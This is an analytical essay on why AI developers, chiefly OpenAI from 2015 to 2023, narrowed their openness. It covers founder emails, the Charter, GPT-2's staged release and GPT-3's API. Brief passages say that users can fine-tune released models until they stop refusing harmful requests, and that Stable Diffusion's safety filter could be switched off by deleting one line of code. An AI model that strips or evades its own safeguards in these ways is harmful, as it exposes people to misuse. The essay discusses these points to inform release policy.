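# Why AI Organizations Changed Their Openness Commitments

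## What AI developers can share, and how to judge why they stopped

Openness in artificial intelligence is the extent to which a developer lets outsiders read about, use, copy and alter its systems. The field inherited a strong habit of sharing because many of its researchers trained in universities, where publishing results is the norm, and many of its programmers came from open-source software, where developers give their code away. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015).

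By 2023, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were selling access to their best models without releasing the models themselves, while Meta was giving its Llama models away. Since then, some developers have become more open and others less. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, records that OpenAI released downloadable language models in August 2025 for the first time since 2019, and that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had become important suppliers of such models. Developers who close a model often cite the danger of misuse, but their critics often suspect a financial motive.

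### What there is to share

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to make the program better at predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer also has an architecture (the design of the program), hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the number of layers), training data, code for training the model and code for running it. A research paper may describe all of this or almost none of it. A developer can also keep everything private and offer API access, which lets customers send requests over the internet to the developer's servers.

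Rival developers want know-how as well as model weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) points out that published hyperparameters spare another developer a costly search for good settings, and that training code lets it rebuild the architecture from scratch. The paper also lists tacit knowledge, the tricks that engineers carry in their heads. Weights are the finished product, so a company that downloads them pays to run the model but not to train it. The paper puts the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model at $1.7 million to $3.4 million, and the cost of running it at between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt.

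Some research requires more than a model's weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain that weights let researchers study how a model works inside and how to secure it, and that a fixed copy keeps an experiment repeatable after a company retires the commercial version. But researchers need the training data to trace a bias to its origin or to check whether a model scored well on a test because it was trained on the questions. API access is even more limiting for some of this work because the developer's filters interfere.

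Someone planning fraud or an attack needs only the weights and architecture, so the data and the paper matter much less to them. Seger and colleagues note that a user could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Users can also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Training code without weights helps few misusers, because few can pay for the training. A developer worried mainly about misuse therefore has a strong reason to withhold weights and a much weaker one to withhold a description of the training data.

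Companies often call a model open source when they have released only the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more of AI systems. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must supply the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". A presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, gives the research models OLMo and Pythia as examples of open-source AI and lists Llama and Mixtral as falling short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe. Llama 2 also fails the freedom-of-use requirement, because its licence excludes commercial users with more than 700 million monthly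 users. Such models are called open-weight. A developer can stop sharing much of what open source requires and still release an open-weight model.

### Why released weights cannot come back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the dividing line at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, the developer can update filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public, because users can run the model on their own machines without sending requests through the developer's servers, and can give copies to anyone.

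There are partial remedies. Hosting sites can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, though determined ones will find another copy. A developer can publish a repaired version, but people exploiting the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited.

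API access doesn't give developers complete control either. If a developer closes a customer's account, the customer still has the answers already received and can use them to train another model, which is called distillation. API access also depends on the weights staying secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

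A company that regrets withholding a model's weights can publish them later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published and can only withhold its next model. A cautious developer therefore gains something by waiting, for example through a staged release like the one OpenAI used for its model GPT-2 in 2019. A developer with a product to sell also gains by waiting.

How much harm a release can do depends on what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons, and found that past studies mostly did not measure marginal risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that merely repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk, yet most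 evaluations still make no systematic comparison. Bengio and colleagues object to the measure itself because each release raises the baseline for the next, so many small, individually acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in danger.

### What counts as breaking a commitment

If OpenAI sells access to a powerful model but publishes neither its weights nor its methods, it could break some commitments and not others.

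OpenAI's 2015 founding statement mostly describes a workplace. It makes an unconditional promise about patents and encourages publishing, but it doesn't mention weights. The imagined release would go against the statement's spirit more than its wording. OpenAI's 2018 charter then said that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". Secrecy would therefore be consistent with the charter if the motive were safety, but not if it were sales.

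A chief executive's essay is less binding. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) reserves the right to update OpenAI's positions and promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why" its principles change. OpenAI would break that promise by failing to explain its secrecy. A licence covers one model and restricts the people who download it, so a developer can close its next model without violating any earlier licence.

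Forecasts of intent fail more gradually. In August 2025 Musk, who by then ran the rival company xAI, wrote that its Grok 3 model would be open source "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Six months later, TechBriefly (2026) reported, he answered "Yes" when asked whether it would happen. If OpenAI had set a date for opening the imagined model, missing it would at first have counted only as a delay. Mozilla's ranking of models has a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped".

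Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaching a founding commitment to open-source its language models, and OpenAI replied that no formal founding agreement existed (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

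### Four explanations and what each predicts

Four motives come up again and again in accounts of these changes. Each should leave somewhat different traces.

| If the motive was | The change should follow | The developer should withhold | When a rival releases something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A test result or incident that reveals a new danger | Weights, and details that help misusers; harmless research still appears | Withholding protects less, so release becomes easier |
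| Revenue | A paid product, or a need for investors' money | Whatever customers would pay for; older models may go free | A free rival lowers the price, so there is less income to protect |
| Competition | A gain or loss of technical lead | Methods, data and settings, even those of no use to a misuser | A leader guards what is left of its lead; a laggard publishes to win users |
| Government pressure | A law, an order or an official request | Whatever officials object to, perhaps in one country only | Companies under the same government move together, whatever foreign rivals do |

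Revenue, meaning what customers pay now, is easily confused with competition, meaning who is ahead. Meta's case shows why the distinction is useful. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta did not depend on selling access to models (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If revenue is the main reason companies stop releasing models openly, those that depend on selling access should stop first, and Meta should stop only when it starts selling access itself.

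Government pressure can also push towards openness. Fortune (2026) reported that in an August 2026 essay Zuckerberg urged Washington to remove hurdles for American open models so that they could beat foreign ones, while Meta announced plans to open the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model. The essay combined an appeal to national policy with a competitive move.

The motives are hard to tell apart because the rows overlap. A more capable model is more dangerous, more valuable to customers, further ahead of rivals and more interesting to officials, so all four motives strengthen together. Withholding weights fits every row. There is even a safety argument for withholding training settings, since Seger and colleagues observe that good hyperparameters could make a released model more capable and possibly more dangerous. xAI's habit of opening old models after newer ones are established looks like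 revenue protection, but it also fits a safety motive because an old model carries less marginal risk.

A developer's response to a rival's release also doesn't clearly show whether it is motivated by safety or competition, because either motive could lead to the same behaviour. OpenAI stated in its 2025 safety framework that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system (Fortune, 2025). This is defensible on marginal-risk reasoning, because the rival's system would already have introduced the danger. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, took it as a sign that competition governs its decisions.

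The motives may coexist. Seger and colleagues attributed the closures they saw by 2023 to both competitive concerns and worries about misuse. It is therefore more useful to ask which motive would have led to closure on its own, and answering that requires some record of what people were thinking.

### Ranking the evidence

Internal documents written at the time rank first as evidence, because their writers were usually working out what to do rather than trying to persuade the public. But many become public through lawsuits, and litigants choose the lines that help them. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer notes of the same call, in which Musk wonders how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a "B-corp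 or C-corp", which are forms of for-profit company. The fuller passage suggests nearly the opposite of what the lawyers' quotation does. But OpenAI also selected its extracts, added its own emphasis, and left a marked gap in one of them.

The same post contains private notes by Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, who worried that if he professed commitment to the non-profit and "three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". According to The Next Web, the judge wrote that his entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", while OpenAI's lawyers said they were cherry-picked from hundreds of pages of reflective writing. The extracts concern money and control. They support the idea that OpenAI's founders felt a pressing need for capital in 2017, but they are not direct evidence of why it later withheld models.

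Sworn testimony ranks next. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, and the other side can question them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reported that three days of such questioning cast some doubt on Musk's version of events. But witnesses were recalling events up to a decade old, and they had a great deal at stake. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Musk owned a competitor. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight, in or out of court. Markov, a former OpenAI employee who backed Musk's side in a court brief, told Fortune (2025) that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if the suit succeeded, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

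Observed behaviour, meaning which files a company posted, when, and under which licence, is the best evidence of what it did, and anyone can check it. It ranks third here only because the question is why the company acted, and the same act often fits several motives. A missing release is even harder to interpret because a delay and a refusal look identical for months.

Anonymous sources can tell reporters about internal rules that no employee would discuss on the record. But readers cannot tell whether a source attended the relevant meeting, heard about it later, or left the company with a grudge. Two newspapers may also be relying on the same person. Anonymous accounts become more credible when a document or a change in the company's behaviour later supports them.

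Public statements rank last as evidence, because companies write them for an audience and can revise them. Altman's essay appeared on 26 April 2026, the day before the Musk trial began, according to Scripps News. In the essay, he calls the old anxiety about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but that 2026 judgement is poor evidence of what anyone believed in 2019. Public statements do record what was said and when, and speakers sometimes reveal a condition on which their position depends. Zuckerberg tied the case for free Llama models to Meta's sources of income, and readers can compare that condition with what Meta later sold.

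## OpenAI's founding promise and the staged release of GPT-2, 2015–2019

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technical chief, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, devoted two sentences to sharing in the announcement of its founding on 11 December 2015. They said OpenAI would share its patents, collaborate freely with other institutions, and encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. Most of the announcement was about OpenAI's purpose. They argued that a non-profit could concentrate on doing good because it owed nobody a financial return. Musk, Altman, Amazon and others had pledged $1 billion to fund it. Fortune (2015) contrasted OpenAI with company laboratories, which often published papers too but ultimately served commercial interests.

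The founders had considered a stronger promise. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes two drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged three days before the launch. In both, OpenAI would work to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". In the final version, the founders wrote only that AI should be widely and evenly distributed, a hope that commits OpenAI to very little. Nobody in the published emails explains the change. The founders were also guarded in the certificate of incorporation they filed in Delaware that month, where they undertook to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

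### What the founders told each other

Altman and Musk had been discussing limits on openness for months before the public announcement. In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied "Agree on all". In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he meant to mention the rule in researchers' contracts. Neither idea appeared in the announcement.

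The announcement was largely a recruiting document. Brockman wanted it to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI paid less than its rivals. Its standard offer in February 2016 was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one person it wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so the freedom to publish could partly make up for the lower pay.

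Three weeks after the launch, an acquaintance wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He read the essay as a warning about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. On his reading, if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one and OpenAI has published everything it knows, an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware can skip the work of making a system safe and build an unsafe one.

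Sutskever accepted the point. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

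This exchange is strong evidence because the people in charge wrote it privately, within weeks of the public announcement. It gives a safety reason for closing later and a competitive reason for staying open until then. Nobody mentions selling anything. But Sutskever was replying quickly to a forwarded email, and he didn't say how anyone would know that AI had come close enough.

In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". So by the spring of 2016 OpenAI's leaders were ready to tell a journalist that openness might be temporary, and why, though the draft did not mention recruitment.

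### The argument over openness in 2016

Musk argued for openness on safety grounds. In remarks in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, he said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have powers that others lacked. Brockman used similar reasoning in his draft for Wired, arguing that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. This reasoning depends on capabilities staying roughly equal and on defence being about as easy as attack. A hard takeoff would break the first condition, because whoever reached it first would soon be far ahead of everyone else.

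The fullest treatment of the question at the time was *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. The paper circulated in 2016 and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* the next year. Bostrom thought that in the short term more openness would mostly do good, because it spreads useful technology. He worried about the period just before someone builds very advanced AI. Publishing code and scientific results helps followers catch up, which shrinks a lead that the leader may need. For example, a laboratory that is a year ahead can spend six months on a safety measure and still finish first. If publication has cut its lead to one month, the same delay would let a rival that may have skipped the measure finish first.

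Bostrom therefore thought that sharing safety techniques and being open about one's goals seemed beneficial at every stage, while sharing source code, science and perhaps capabilities could become harmful later. He didn't give a single verdict on openness, partly because the answer depends on whose interests count. Faster progress benefits people alive today in a way that it doesn't benefit future generations, who care more about whether the transition to advanced AI goes safely.

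Sutskever's email follows much the same pattern, with openness now and less later. A laboratory that believes Bostrom's argument has a safety reason to protect its lead over competitors. It would therefore withhold even methods and settings that no criminal could use, which would otherwise suggest plain rivalry. Safety and competition would both be reasons for the same secrecy, and even the laboratory's own staff may not be able to tell which one motivates it.

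### Money, security and the 2018 Charter

In early 2016 Sutskever thought the field lacked ideas more than computers, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". Openness helped attract those people. By the summer of 2017 he was putting more emphasis on computing power. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he reported that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. OpenAI was then training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and single experiments were using thousands of processor cores. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He also guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

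The non-profit had nothing like that. According to OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, a small part of the $1 billion the founders had announced. A promise to publish can attract researchers who would otherwise cost more, but it doesn't pay for hardware, and investors who do generally want something exclusive in return. So openness was worth less to OpenAI in 2017 than at its launch, even if nobody's view of the dangers had changed.

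Musk also raised a security concern in July 2017, when he forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from research non-profit to a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018, and eventually to a government project. They were discussing the organization's structure, not its publications, but people who worry about a foreign government obtaining their work will have some reservations about posting it online.

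Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after failing to agree with the others on who would control a for-profit company. In its Charter, published that April, OpenAI said it was still "publishing most of our AI research" but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. This is close to what Sutskever had written privately two years before, and it keeps Bostrom's exception for safety work.

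In this clause, OpenAI made a forecast but didn't say what kind of result it would withhold, who would decide, or how an outsider could tell a safety concern from some other concern. Elsewhere in the Charter, it wrote that it would need to "marshal substantial resources" and stay at the cutting edge of capabilities, but it didn't give either as a reason to publish less.

### A non-profit with nothing to sell

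In November 2018, seven months after the Charter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restricted publication of its research much more abruptly than OpenAI had. MIRI, a small charity in Berkeley, California, had no customers and was then working on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the organization unless they explicitly decided to publish, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

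One of Soares's reasons was that a better theoretical understanding of how intelligent systems work might help other people build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. He also argued that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to publish, and that they would save the time spent explaining half-finished work to outsiders.

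MIRI lived on donations and had no product to protect. If anything, secrecy made fundraising harder, because donors could no longer see what they were paying for. Its decision shows that people who believe AI research is dangerous will sometimes keep their work private even when they have no prospect of earning money from it. That makes OpenAI's safety explanation more believable than if only companies with something to sell had used it. It doesn't show that the same belief was decisive at OpenAI, which had much larger expenses and was about to look for investors. MIRI's policy also prevented outsiders from checking its work, as OpenAI's later would. In December 2020 MIRI reported that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main effort, and the public had no way to verify their account of what had gone wrong.

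### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI first acted on its Charter clause on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on text from 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had rated well. Given a few tries, GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose in almost any style, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

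OpenAI published a paper about the model and released a version about one-twelfth of its size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, citing concerns that people would use large models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The researchers were worried about misleading news, impersonation, fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. They quoted the Charter clause and wrote that the concerns it had anticipated might be starting to arise. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among those who signed the post.

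OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for a discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long academic survey of large AI models, says the aim was to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

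OpenAI based its decision to stage GPT-2's release on samples that looked convincing and a list of ways people might misuse them. No incident had prompted the decision, and OpenAI had no measurements of misuse. This was a weaker basis than a test showing a specific danger, but OpenAI could hardly have waited for proof of harm, because nobody can recall released weights.

The plan for a gradual release came later. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted what it called staged release in May, when it published the next size up and began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners. The full sequence ran as follows. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.)

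| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Large sets of sample outputs, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Code, a better detector, and a summary of the model's known biases |

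In its August update, OpenAI said it planned to release the last version in a few months, but that a partner's findings or actual abuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan. This made the staged release a real test, at least on paper, since some results would have stopped the last version from coming out. OpenAI had no established schedule to follow. Solaiman later observed that substantial research into a model's social effects can take weeks, months or sometimes years.

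### What the partners found

OpenAI worked with four research organizations to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's output, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists could do with it. A group at the University of Oregon worked on bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output.

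In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person chose among the model's samples as it wrote, to imitate a disinformation campaign with human staff, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI wrote in August that results like these made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. It announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

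By November the Cornell researchers had scored three sizes of GPT-2 for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This is an early use of marginal risk, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline. The November increase of 0.19 points looked small partly because the August release had already added 0.65, which illustrates the objection that Bengio and colleagues raise to such comparisons.

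Detection was less encouraging. OpenAI estimated in August that a useful detector would have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's November detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use without human judgement and information about where a text had come from. Fine-tuning a model made detection harder still, and the Middlebury researchers had shown that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

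The studies confirmed that GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI had feared, but they didn't find anyone using it that way. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The finding is reassuring about the smaller models, which had been public for three to nine months, but much less so about the full model, whose official weights were only then becoming public. Some misuse may also have gone undetected, since successful spammers have no reason to report what they do.

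### The people who copied it

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-size model. Two attempts show how much the missing details hindered replication.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about a week on computers that Google lent him through a research programme. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. People did, so he kept it private. OpenAI then helped him evaluate the model, which was far weaker than he had thought. He reported in *Addendum* that GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower is better. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but small differences in the training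 settings had greatly affected the result. He still declined to release the model, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one and because releasing it would undermine his argument for restraint.

Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did better. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a full-size copy that performed about as well as the original on most of the standard texts they tried, for around $50,000 of cloud computing. They collected their own training data by following OpenAI's description and took most of the code and settings from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, whose developers had held back their own largest version. OpenAI's secrecy about training therefore failed because another laboratory had published enough to fill the gap. Gokaslan and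 colleagues released their weights after OpenAI's August update, arguing that many others could build such a copy and that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

From then on, anyone who wanted a model of roughly GPT-2's quality could download one, so withholding the original prevented very little. In November OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of the full process. By its own account, then, OpenAI withheld the model for the last two months or so mainly as a demonstration.

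### Publicity or precedent

Some AI researchers had dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt from the start, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but did not claim to know the answer. He noted that OpenAI's argument was specifically about scale, and that even OpenAI wasn't confident of it.

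Other critics thought the policy was harmful or pointless. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had used a staged release for Grover, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

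Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the purpose was to set a precedent. If AI researchers were ever to build AGI, they would need past examples of how to handle dangerous research, and if there weren't any, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". This answer is coherent, but it makes GPT-2's actual danger almost irrelevant. If the staged release was practice, it was worth doing even if GPT-2 was harmless, so no later finding about the model could show that it had been a mistake.

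OpenAI gained from the attention, and it ended both the February and the November posts by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But after February it also paid for nine months of follow-up and published results that made its original fears look exaggerated, which a company that wanted only publicity would not have needed to do. The researchers probably meant what they wrote about misuse, and OpenAI probably welcomed the attention too.

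The experiment had some influence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model of its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no bigger than what was already public. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for the staged release. The 2021 survey recommended that independent auditors examine models during staged releases, and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't lose their access for reporting bad news.

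Clark has since conceded part of the criticism. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark maintains that well-founded forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that people in his field have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Clark considers this a serious problem when they use imagined risks to justify present policy. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

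### A company with investors

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2 and two months before the second stage, OpenAI created a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit. Investors could earn a return only up to a limit, hence the name "capped-profit". Tufts University's Fletcher School reports that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and that its share of future profits would stop at 100 times its investment. Microsoft's money arrived in July, before the third stage.

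The later GPT-2 releases don't fit the idea that OpenAI withheld the model because of investors. OpenAI did stop giving away its best model just as it was preparing to take investors' money. But if the investors had objected to free weights, OpenAI should have become more closed after March. Instead, it released three larger versions, the last and most valuable of them months after Microsoft had invested. OpenAI also had no language product in 2019 for a free GPT-2 to undercut.

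Safety concerns explain less well why OpenAI never published the complete training data, even after it had released the weights and found no strong evidence of misuse. The data would have helped rivals and honest researchers more than it would have helped spammers. Copyright may also have been a reason, because the text came from millions of other people's web pages. OpenAI's 2019 posts don't establish which of these reasons mattered.

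GPT-2 is therefore reasonably good evidence that safety concerns could lead OpenAI to withhold a model when it had no sales to protect, but poor evidence of what it would do with a model that customers would pay for, which it first had with GPT-3 in 2020. Altman now thinks the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but he still credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", the practice of letting society get used to each new level of AI before the next arrives. The staged release of GPT-2 ended with the weights public, whereas a company can practise iterative deployment indefinitely without releasing any weights.

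### A broken promise or an undisclosed plan

The 2016 email is the best evidence that OpenAI always meant to become less open. When Musk sued in early 2024, OpenAI published it and argued that he had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email damages Musk's position, since he had agreed to exactly this in one word. But in the main text of its post, OpenAI cut off the quotation just before Sutskever's remark about recruitment, the part that reflects worst on the founders. Musk's private agreement also can't show what other donors, or the researchers who took lower pay to join, understood from the public announcement.

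OpenAI's founders expected to share less as AI became more dangerous. Brockman was willing to tell Wired so within months, and OpenAI said it publicly in the Charter, so "undisclosed plan" is too strong for most of what happened between 2015 and 2019. But the founders kept private how far openness served to attract staff, and therefore how easily it might lapse once money became a greater constraint than hiring. OpenAI had encouraged publication without guaranteeing it, and had released GPT-2 in full by the end of 2019, so "broken promise" doesn't fit these years well either.

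Sutskever's email, Brockman's draft and the Charter all give danger as the reason to share less. In the founding announcement, OpenAI said that freedom from financial obligations would let it put humanity first. A later decision to withhold research because it was commercially valuable would therefore have contradicted the founders' stated reasons, public and private, even if it broke no specific promise.

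A court dismissed Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken a binding commitment to openness. OpenAI had published the Charter clause almost six years before he first sued, and had announced the capped-profit company nearly five years before.

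## OpenAI's move to paid access and undisclosed methods, 2020–2023

OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI has never released its weights, but it did publish a long and detailed paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave the number of layers (96), the main training settings, the amount of computing, and the five collections of text used for training, with their proportions. It also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, and that the researchers hadn't retrained the model to fix this because of the cost.

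A competitor with enough money could have learned from the GPT-3 paper roughly how to build the model, although OpenAI didn't publish the training text and described two of the collections only as "internet-based books corpora". If OpenAI had been worried mainly about rivals in 2020, it would have withheld the method too. Publishing the method but withholding the weights makes more sense for a company that fears misuse or plans to sell access.

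### Why GPT-3 came only as a service

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API through which approved customers could send GPT-3 text and get a continuation back. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models instead: selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts", few organizations could run such large models, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

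GPT-3's size made it hard to run. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 350 gigabytes, while the best graphics cards for home computers at the time held about 24. An API was therefore more useful to a small business than a download. But the cost of running GPT-3 was a good reason only to sell a service, not to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have offered both, and universities and large companies could have run their own copies.

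The misuse argument was better supported. Brown and colleagues had found that people struggled to tell GPT-3's news articles from those written by humans. OpenAI also used the control that the API gave it to review each customer's application before launch, asking how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it. It promised to cut off anyone using GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

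Fear of misuse doesn't explain everything OpenAI withheld, though. Brown and colleagues had trained eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Releasing that version would have added almost no danger, and it would have run on an ordinary computer. OpenAI may not have thought it worth publishing, although it had begun the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 with a model of almost the same size.

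The remaining reason is money, which OpenAI listed first. The admission is believable because OpenAI had once advertised its freedom from financial obligations, and it gained nothing in reputation by saying that it was withholding a model partly to sell it. The reason was also new. In the Charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but had not mentioned sales.

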